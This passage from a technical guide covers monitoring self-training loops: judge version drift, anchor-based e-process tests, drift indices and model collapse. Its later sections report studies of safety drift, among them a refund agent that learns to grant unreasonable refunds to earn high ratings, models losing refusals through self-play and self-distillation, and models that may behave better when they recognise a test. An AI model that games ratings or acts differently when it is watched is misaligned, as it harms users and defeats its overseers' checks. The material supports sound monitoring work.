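| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled by reviewers | 150 | 50 |
| Bad in the sample | 30 (20%) | 45 (90%) |
| Estimated bad outputs | 200 | 8,100 |
| Estimated good outputs | 800 | 900 |

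The judge accepts about 200 of 8,300 bad outputs, or 2.4%. Unweighted counts from the sample would give 30 of 75, or 40%. The weighted figures also show that the judge rejects 900 of 1,700 good outputs, more than half. An audit of accepted items alone would miss these rejections. A loop like this has fairly clean training data but may be losing valid methods.

The same approach works within the accepted outputs. Developers can label more of the highest-scoring, longest or most unusual ones, where over-optimisation is likely to appear first. Every output must still have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled, and developers weight each label by the inverse of that chance.

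Developers should also use different evaluators for training and testing. If the judge that filters the data also scores the new model, it counts every error that training has amplified as an improvement. After 30 rounds in the earlier example, that judge would pass 94% of the model's answers, although only 56% would be right. A judge from another model family is better, but it may make some of the same mistakes, so people should check its scores too.

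If developers use an audit to improve the judge's prompt, they need new labels to measure the result. Kleinkop and colleagues compared revising a rubric-based judge's prompt on a fixed schedule with revising it when recent errors triggered a change. The judge's typical error over a whole stream was 0.53 points on the fixed schedule, 0.47 with the most responsive trigger setting and 0.56 with the least responsive. In this experiment, the judge received a human score for every item immediately and at no cost. A real loop gets far fewer labels and gets them later, so it may train on a judge's new errors for a round or more before an audit finds them.

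## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Suppose a judge gives a model's answers an average score of 0.70 in one round and 0.64 in the next. Either the answers are worse or the judge is stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A new judge may be more accurate, have different biases or fail on different kinds of question, and the software that reads its verdicts may also behave differently.

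A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the last, so developers trying to explain a change in scores can't assume that the newer judge is stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by about 0.7.

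Developers who still have the old judge can score the new answers with both versions. But many judges run on a provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw a version without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for this situation.

### The anchor set and the attribution rule

Li's method monitors a deployed product, such as a chatbot, and works as follows.

1. Before monitoring starts, people score every item in a fixed anchor set. The judge scores the same items, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
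2. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth item.
3. One test checks whether the judge's scores for the product have fallen.
4. Another test checks whether the judge's gap to the human scores on the anchors has changed.
5. A rule combines the two results into a verdict.

The anchors and their human scores stay the same, so the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on them can change only if the judge changes, not if the product declines.

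If y is the judge's score and h the human score, both from 0 to 1, Li defines the gap as

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

An average gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human reviewers give the same score on average. The human scores aren't strictly needed to detect a change, because they are the same before and after and cancel out of the comparison, but they show whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

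A stricter judge lowers the product's scores as well as the anchors', so both tests may raise an alarm, and the product test may do so first. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product is worse.

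The verdict is "judge" even if the product has also declined, because a changed judge's scores are no longer good evidence about the product. The developers then have to validate the judge again before they can tell whether the product has declined.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

The chance of a false alarm grows when developers repeat a 5% significance test as new scores arrive, just as it does when they run many different tests. If each test uses all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising towards 100%. A test on a rolling window of recent scores has the same problem, and its average keeps fluctuating because the window drops older scores.

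The Bonferroni correction described earlier doesn't solve this, because it requires developers to know the number of tests in advance, and monitoring has no fixed end.

### The e-process as a bet

An e-process is a test that developers can check as often as they like. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has changed. To bet that the gap has risen above its baseline q, the gambler chooses a bet size λ before seeing the next anchor score. That score then multiplies the wealth by

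1 + λ(g − q)

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the expected wealth doesn't grow. A separate bet, with q − g in place of g − q, tests for a fall in the gap. The bet size has an upper limit, which is 2 when q is 0.5, so that the wealth never becomes negative.

Under Ville's inequality, wealth that isn't expected to grow has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. For example, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025). The limit covers the whole series, so developers can check the wealth after every score and stop whenever they want without raising the false alarm rate above 1/c.

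Li's judge scores each answer on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. Each quality has two bets, one on a rise and one on a fall, which makes ten in total. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, each bet can have at most a 0.5% chance of causing one, so the alarm sounds when any bet's wealth reaches 200. Li allowed an overall chance of 10%, which lowers the threshold to 100.

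Suppose the baseline gap is 0.5 and a new version of the judge raises the average to 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This means the judge's scores have risen by a tenth of the scale. With a bet size of 2, a gap of exactly 0.55 multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and 56 such scores in a row would bring it to 200. Real scores vary, which slows the growth. Gaps of 0.65 and 0.45 multiply the wealth by 1.3 and 0.9, or 1.17 together, while two gaps of 0.55 multiply it by 1.21.

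If δ is the shift in the gap and σ its standard deviation, the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth is approximately

λδ − λ²(δ² + σ²)/2 = 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075

per anchor. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, so the alarm takes about 5.3/0.075, or 70 anchors. If every tenth item is an anchor, that is 700 items. A shift half as large takes about 180 anchors at the same bet size.

If the judge hasn't changed, the same bet usually shrinks the wealth, typically to about 0.2 after 70 anchors. The average stays at 1 only because a few runs do much better by chance. Developers don't know the size of a shift in advance, so Li sets each bet from the earlier gaps, dividing their average deviation from the baseline by their average squared deviation and capping the result at the limit.

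### How well the attribution works

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, drawn from 1,498 chatbot answers with human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. The change came after 300 items, and Li ran each condition 60 times. A cheap judge scored every item, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of them. The main setup used 200 anchors and re-scored one after every fifth item.

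In one condition, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. It was slightly more lenient, scoring up to 0.07 higher on a scale of 0 to 1. All 60 runs ended with the verdict "judge", typically about 500 items after the change. Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms were false alarms before the change. The product was never identified as the cause, but this was partly guaranteed, because the product test detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

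The harder case used the same judge with a stricter prompt that told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five qualities, so an unchanged product could appear to have declined. The next table shows how many of the 120 runs correctly identified the judge. Li repeated the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) without adjusting any settings.

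| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

In half of these runs the product had also declined, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. For summaries, Li claims 240 correct runs out of 240 in the abstract but reports results for only 120. The stricter prompt lowered the scores for summaries further, by 0.10 to 0.23, so the anchor test raised an alarm sooner, after about 205 items instead of 370. The new version was harder to detect on summaries, where the method caught it in 50 of 60 runs.

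The anchor test has to be fast enough to keep up with the product test. In another experiment, Li used only 50 anchors, re-scored one after every 20 items, and lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With a guard window of 50 items, the method misclassified the judge's change as a product change in 48 of 60 runs.

Li also ran a rolling z-test (an ordinary significance test on recent scores) on the same anchor data. It gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries, compared with 3% for the e-process on both. When the judge's version did change, the z-test raised an alarm in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, but in 16 of them the alarm came before the change. A Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, gave few false alarms after calibration but detected the new version in only 8% of runs. Li didn't include a z-test corrected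 for repeated use, so the comparison is stronger evidence for correcting for repeated use than for choosing an e-process over every alternative.

The method was less reliable when only the product got worse. It was correct in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

With a guard window of 50 items, monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. The 110 correct runs required a window of 300 items, which raised the cost to between 68% and 71%. The anchors accounted for about 20 percentage points of the cost. A setup that cost only 21% as much as full scoring missed most declines in the product.

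All the runs reused one stored set of scores for each version of the judge. The 60 detections therefore show that the method reliably catches this particular version change, but it might do worse on others. In practice, a judge may also score the same item differently each time, which stored scores don't capture. A baseline from a single pass would then be slightly wrong, and a test that runs indefinitely would eventually raise a false alarm over even a tiny error. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the error, and betting only on shifts above a small tolerance keeps the remaining error from causing an alarm.

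### Changes that an average gap misses

Li's test follows the average gap, but a judge can change in ways that barely affect the average. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak research proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These differences largely cancelled out, so the average score shifted by only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been chance. But switching versions replaced 39% of the proposals in the top 30%, about 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored everything twice. A self-training loop that kept the top 30% would have trained on substantially different data depending on the version.

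Mistral Small 3.2 failed in another way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments were still specific to each one. The average score also rose, so an anchor test might raise an alarm, but developers would see only that the judge had become more lenient, not that it had stopped distinguishing between proposals. The top 30% changed by 59%, but most of that was noise, since about 45% changed on average when the same version scored the set twice.

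Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. Developers ask three questions in order:

- **Can the judge still tell good items from bad?** If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates known good items from known bad ones, they should not use it.
- **Has the ranking changed more than it does between two passes by the same version?** If so, they should re-score the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
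- **Has only the average moved?** If so, they can correct the scores with a formula fitted on the anchors.

The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit then gave sensible diagnoses for two further version changes. The audit needs anchors that resemble the items in actual use. The anchors understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger set, and overstated the shift for Gemma, which was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the larger set.

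A uniform shift in the judge's scores has no effect on a loop that keeps the best of several answers to each question. But if the loop keeps every answer above a fixed score, the shift changes how many bad answers enter the training data.

### An unchanged judge and new kinds of output

A fixed anchor set also can't reveal an unchanged judge's mistakes on new kinds of output. Kleinkop and colleagues use the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the items have changed. Their system, PromptOps, starts the prompt revisions discussed in the previous section either on a schedule or when the judge's average error against human scores over the last 20 or 50 items passes a threshold.

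In one version, a stronger model writes twelve new scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. PromptOps tests all twelve and the current rubric on the same sample and keeps the best. The setback described earlier occurred in all twelve configurations that Kleinkop and colleagues tested, with their advantage over the original prompt shrinking just after the cases changed. By the end, all twelve configurations were again better than the original prompt, though most had not regained their full earlier advantage.

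PromptOps corrects the judge without establishing why its error rose. The cause could be a new judge version or new kinds of item. Each revised prompt also changes the judge in Li's sense, so it could set off the anchor alarm. Developers who combine the two methods should re-score the whole anchor set after every revision and restart the anchor test from the new baseline. They should also keep the original baseline, because small changes can add up.

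Together, anchors and freshly labelled outputs can separate the main explanations for a fall in the average score:

| Judge's gap to human scores on anchors | Gap on fresh outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model is worse |
| Changed | Changed by a similar amount | The judge has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | An unchanged judge is misjudging new kinds of output |

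In the last two cases the model may also be worse, and the human scores for the fresh outputs will show whether it is. People label the anchors only once, so the anchors are practical for frequent checks between the audits described earlier.

### Adapting the method to a training loop

Li's product test assumes that a healthy product's scores stay roughly the same. In a training loop, the model is supposed to change every round and its scores are supposed to rise. A judge that becomes more lenient can therefore make the model appear to improve, so developers need to test for rises as well as falls.

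Unlike someone monitoring live traffic, they can also save the old model's answers to a fixed set of questions and have the new judge score them. In the opening example, the old judge gave the old answers 0.70 and the new judge gave the new answers 0.64. If the new judge gives the old answers 0.65, 0.05 of the fall comes from the judge and only 0.01 from the model. This calculation assumes the judge's change affects both sets of answers equally. The Gemma results show it may not, so people should check a sample from each set.

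A late alarm does more harm in a training loop than in a product, because training builds the judge's mistakes into the next model. In the worked example, the changed judge would filter about 700 items before the alarm. Developers should therefore re-score the anchors at the start of each round, before the judge filters anything. The anchor result is then available before any of the new model's scores, so developers don't need a guard window.

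In a self-rewarding loop such as Yuan and colleagues', the judge changes every round, so an alarm for any change in the judge adds little. Tracking whether the judge accepts more of the bad anchors than before is more useful. The anchors must also stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the right scores for them without becoming a better judge.

**Tests on many versions.** Each round also produces a new model to compare with the old one. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) applies an e-process to this comparison for agents that rewrite their own prompts. The wealth starts at 1 for each new version. As in McNemar's test, only the questions that exactly one version gets right affect the result. With a bet size of 0.5, each of these questions multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new version got it right and by 0.5 if the old one did. The agent adopts the new version if the wealth reaches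 20, which keeps the chance of adopting a version that is no better at or below 5%.

The same bet can test for a decline if the two versions swap roles. In the earlier regression example, where the new model lost 40 items and gained 20, McNemar's test found a significant decline. A bet of 0.5 on a decline would end with a wealth of about 10, below the alarm threshold of 20, while a bet of one third would end at about 30. A test that allows checking at any time is therefore less sensitive, and its result can depend on the size of the bet.

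When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every change with a higher score adopted 13 to 21 useless changes per run, while agents using PACE adopted almost none. However, the 5% limit applies to each version separately, so a loop that tests 20 useless versions could still adopt one on average. ZayxShawn found that a correction across rounds was too strict and sometimes rejected the real improvement.

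Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a less strict correction. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of adopted changes that make the agent worse by more than a chosen tolerance. It also requires stronger evidence when test items have been used in earlier rounds. Across their experiments, TRUST reduced the share of adopted changes that were no improvement to 2.8%, from 45.6% when keeping every change that raised the score. The limit is guaranteed only if the correction for reused items is large enough, and developers can't observe directly whether it is.

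Both methods were tested on agents whose underlying model stayed fixed, so it is still unknown how well they work when each round changes the model's weights. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that adopting a change can also alter the distribution on which the agent is judged. The effect may be stronger in a training loop, where the adopted model generates the next round's training data.

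## Monitoring the model for slow drift

A slow decline can pass a significance test every round, just as it can stay within a gate's fixed tolerance. Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests, and each round of training reduces that number by five. In one round, the model might stop refusing ten requests and start refusing five others. McNemar's test then gives z = 5/√15, or about 1.3, so a gate that rejects only significant declines accepts the new version. After ten rounds the model refuses only 440 requests. Compared with the original model, it has lost 55 refusals and gained five, so z is 50/√60, or about 6.5, and the decline is significant.

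Monitoring means taking the same measurements every round and examining the whole series. It can also cover behaviour that has no pass mark, such as how often the model uses a particular word.

### Reference points

Developers can compare a model with its predecessor, with the original model or with a written specification. Comparing it with its predecessor shows when a sudden change happened. Comparing it with the original model also catches slow changes, but counts every intended improvement as change.

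KL divergence is more useful when each new model is compared with both its predecessor and the original. When changes are small, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each of ten rounds produces a model with a divergence of 0.01 from its predecessor. The divergence from the original is about 10² × 0.01, or 1.0, if every round moves the model in the same direction, but only about 0.1 on average if the directions are unrelated. A divergence from the original far above the sum of the divergences between rounds therefore means that the rounds keep moving the model the same way.

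A specification states what behaviour is acceptable, for example that the model must refuse certain requests or return valid code. Unlike the other two references, it can reveal faults that the original model already had, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down.

### Signals

All the signals below need a fixed set of prompts and fixed sampling settings, as diversity measurements do.

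| Signal | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Sample answers from the new model p and average log p(y) − log q(y), where q is the reference model | A rare habit |
| Word frequencies | Count the answers that contain each word | A change in what the answers recommend |
| Format | Record length, lists, code blocks and similar features | Wrong content in the usual layout |
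| Refusals | Count refusals of harmful and of harmless requests | Harm that no test prompt invites |
| Internal representations | Compare the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt | Whether the change is harmful |

Monitoring needs more than one signal because a rare word can become much more common while the KL divergence barely rises. If a word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens becomes 175% more common, this adds only about 0.0001 to the KL divergence per token, or 0.05 over a 500-token answer. By comparison, keeping the correct quarter of the answers to the divisor problem gave a divergence of 1.39.

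Counting how often the word appears detects the same change easily. In a million tokens from each model, the count rises from about 100 to 275, a difference of about nine standard errors. Even when developers test 50,000 words with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is only about 4.9 standard errors. Counting the answers that contain the word is safer than counting every occurrence, because one odd answer may repeat it many times. If developers check the counts every round, they also need a sequential alarm like the one described in the previous section.

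### The goblin case

A habit of this kind spread through several of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the company first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

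Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

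The company describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained the creature words. The model then used the words more often, and some of its outputs went into the supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

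OpenAI has direct evidence that the reward favoured these words, but it inferred how they spread, since it does not report training a comparison model without the reward. The inference is plausible because GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, so a monitor should also test the model without it.

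Developers could have caught the habit early by counting words in responses to fixed prompts, comparing the counts with an older model's, and splitting them by personality. The split matters because an overall average dilutes a change confined to one personality. If a word is equally common everywhere and then becomes ten times as common in 2.5% of responses, its overall frequency rises by only 22.5%. Developers could also check which words a reward favours before they train on it.

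A general benchmark would have shown nothing unusual, because it measures whether an answer is correct or a program works, and a correct explanation that mentions a goblin still scores full marks. OpenAI contrasts the case with faults that show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric.

### A combined drift index

Developers can also merge several signals into one number. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index (GDI) that compares a model's current answer to a task with a baseline answer:

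GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical

- **Semantic** drift is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.
- **Distributional** drift is the Wasserstein distance between the baseline embeddings and recent ones, which is the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other.
- **Structural** drift is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
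- **Lexical** drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answers' token frequencies, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

The researchers fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. Suppose a rewritten solution to the divisor problem scores 0.1 for semantic drift, 0.2 for distributional, 0.6 for structural and 0.3 for lexical. Its GDI is 0.038 + 0.058 + 0.126 + 0.036, or about 0.26, which is below the threshold. Structural and lexical drift alone cannot set off the alarm, because together they contribute at most 0.33.

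Separate constraint checks cover requirements that an answer must meet whatever its GDI. For example, programs must be valid Python and use only permitted imports, and factual answers must not contain fabrications. The loop stops immediately if an answer meets none of its constraints. It also stops if the GDI passes the threshold, if quality seems likely to drop from its earlier best, or if quality has stopped changing.

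Sahoo and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 from each of three benchmarks, for up to 20 cycles per task.

| | Programming (HumanEval) | Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.689 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.805 |
| Average GDI | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 170 | 0 |

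Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in maths, but by only 3.8% on factual questions. Of the 170 violations on factual questions, fabrication caused 91 and overconfidence caused 48. The average GDI stayed below 0.44 in all three areas.

These results do not show that the safeguards prevented drift, because the researchers never ran the same loop without them. They write that an unguarded loop "would likely" drift more, but the index might have stayed just as low with no monitoring.

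The paper's figures also conflict. One sentence gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. A later passage repeats 91.5%, but a figure caption gives the share that did not converge within 20 cycles as 72.5%. The paper counts 3,780 cycles in total, which is the number if all 189 tasks ran for 20 cycles. If 173 tasks had stopped after an average of about eight cycles, as the paper reports elsewhere, the total would be closer to 1,700. The paper also gives the size of the calibration set as six tasks in one place and 18 in another.

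The experiment also does not appear to involve any training. The paper presents each cycle as a new model, but the procedure it describes puts feedback on the last answer into a prompt and has the model try again. It describes no update to the weights. The results therefore apply to repeated revision of an answer and do not show how the index would behave when a loop changes the model itself.

### Internal signs of collapse

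In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained the model every round and looked for internal changes that come before a fall in its scores. The main experiment used a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Zhang tracked two signals on 2,000 fixed prompts without human labels. Anchor entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's predictions on those prompts. Representation drift is the squared distance between the model's average internal representations in two successive rounds, relative to the size of those representations.

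Both signals shrank as the model collapsed. As representation drift shrinks, each version differs less from the one before it, so a developer who compares only successive rounds could easily mistake the collapse for stability.

Zhang dated the hidden decline from the round in which entropy fell below half its starting value, and visible collapse from the round in which perplexity on held-out text rose permanently above five times its lowest value so far. Over five runs, the hidden decline began at a median of round 4 and visible collapse at a median of round 6. Zhang reports that the hidden decline came first in all five runs, but the paper's quartiles imply that in at least one run it began no earlier than visible collapse.

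A second experiment shows that how early the warning comes depends on these thresholds. In it, Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on its own text, starting from Wikipedia articles.

| Round | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy with 10% real data | Perplexity with 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
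| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real data, entropy fell below half its starting value in round 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum in round 7. This three-round lead depends on the perplexity threshold, because perplexity had already doubled by round 4 and a stricter alarm would have gone off at the same time. Rounds 1 and 2 are better evidence for Zhang's idea, because entropy fell steadily while perplexity was improving.

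The same rule raises a false alarm for the run with 10% real data. Its entropy fell below 1.74, half the starting value, in rounds 2 and 3 but then recovered, and its perplexity ended slightly better than it began. Falling entropy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that a model is collapsing.

Zhang's regulator responds by reducing the share of synthetic data in the next round. It calculates a trust value from the latest entropy H and the starting entropy H_0:

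trust = (H / H_0)², kept between 0.2 and 1

If entropy falls to 70% of its starting value, trust is 0.49, and the regulator cuts the planned share of synthetic data accordingly. On TinyStories, all the unregulated runs collapsed, while the regulated runs ended with an average perplexity of 11.9.

Simpler rules did as well as the regulator. A constant synthetic share of 27%, the regulator's average, gave a perplexity of 10.9, and a randomly shuffled trust schedule gave 11.6. The benefit seems to come from using less synthetic data, whether or not entropy guides the choice. Zhang replies that a developer would not know in advance that 27% was suitable. Zhang also argues that an adaptive rule should do better when conditions change, but the experiments did not test this.

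In one run, Zhang also tried to repair the model from different rounds with a short period of training that included 0.5% real data. Perplexity after the repair was 64 from round 2, 57 from round 4, 92 from round 6 and 124 from round 8. Waiting made repair harder, but only from about the time the collapse became visible. A longer repair with 10% real data brought perplexity to between 37 and 41 for all four versions.

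### Drift in safety behaviour

In several self-training experiments, models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training had nothing to do with safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method in which one model writes and solves programming tasks. All of them scored lower on safety tests after training. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the generated tasks contained no openly harmful content.

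After self-play had made one model less safe, a short round of safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-play. Early detection is more valuable because the loss is not easy to reverse.

Shao and colleagues found a more sudden change in a customer-service agent that kept its weights fixed and learned from a memory of past cases. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Between rounds 50 and 60, it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A monitor that looks only for a steady trend could miss a jump like this. *SEABench* (2026) argues that the before-and-after comparisons in this work do not establish which event caused a failure, or rule out chance. It addresses this problem for agents with fixed weights, like the refund agent, so it remains unclear which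 events cause failures in self-trained models.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) measured a larger loss in three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of the harmful requests in a 520-item test. After 500 training steps with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, the novelty-rewarding method described earlier, they refused about 70% to 75%. Most of the loss occurred in the first 200 steps. EVOL-RL evidently does not preserve refusals, even though it keeps solutions varied.

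One proposal uses the model's internal features as the reference. It identifies the features that contribute most to refusals in the original model, under 2% of the total, and holds them close to their original values during training. This assumes that the same features continue to produce refusals as the model changes. *SafeEvo* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It tracked the circuits behind refusals while models underwent safety training and found that they were unstable and that more than one circuit could produce refusals. A monitor tied to one set of features could therefore raise a false alarm when the model still refuses but uses different features to do so.

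**Recursive self-distillation.** The largest decline comes from a loop with no obvious source of harm. In self-distillation, the model answers with an extra cue in its prompt, then learns to give the same answers without it. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next step. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely. The cue was a harmless word or phrase, such as "Excellent".

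On a separate test of 440 harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. Performance on maths and instruction following held up, so an ordinary capability test would not have detected the change. A control cue that told the model not to help did not produce the effect.

These figures are close to a worst case. They come from the training stage at which misalignment peaked, and randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the problem. Harmless prompts caused it only when they were chosen by a search for those most likely to do so. With these prompts, Qwen's compliance reached 83%, but it scored only 24% on a second benchmark, which grades how harmful the answers are. Counting refusals alone can therefore overstate the harm, so a monitor should also grade the model's answers.

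### Measuring a change in disposition

Small changes in safety behaviour are hard to distinguish from noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a test for such changes as a laboratory would check a new scale. The test measures dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as accepting human oversight or declining unnecessary power. It has 30 questions on each of these two tendencies, with each question in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers.

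Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. On the questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference included zero in 38 of 40 cases, as expected. He then calculated the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time, 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this change was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for noisier cases. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

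If a test can detect changes of about 3 points and the model loses one point per round, comparing it with the original model would probably reveal the decline after three or four rounds. Detecting changes half as large takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, because most of the noise comes from the model's own random sampling.

To test the instrument on known amounts of drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the model on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows the change, in points, in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last row gives a measure of power-seeking based on how far the model's activations had moved in a direction associated with it.

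| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the instrument detected almost none of the drift until 90% of the data was harmful, although the same weights gave very different answers with reasoning off. When 75% of the data was harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the final answers, so the model was not following harmful reasoning with acceptable answers. Developers who monitor a reasoning model should test it in both settings, since users may shorten or turn off the reasoning to save money.

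In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the overall score moved by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. The instrument cannot detect changes in dispositions it does not test, or changes in a model that deliberately behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaplan used deliberately harmful data and two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the experiments test the instrument and do not estimate how much drift self-training causes.

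### Why distance does not measure harm

A large distance from the original model can mean that training has worked. Suppose one model's answer to the divisor problem changes from 23 to 24, and another's changes from 24 to 23. A symmetric measure, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the distance between embeddings, gives both changes the same score, although one corrects a mistake and the other introduces one. The score will also be small, because only one number in the solution changes.

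KL divergence is not symmetric, but it too contains no information about which answers are right.

Internal readings with alarming names should be interpreted with the same caution. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and harmful content then shifted it further by about half as much. Yet the model trained on correct advice showed no more self-interest in its answers. The reading evidently responded to fine-tuning in general as well as to the trait.

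Training on correct advice also did some harm, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Harmless training data can therefore still cause harmful drift, so developers have to measure the model's behaviour itself.

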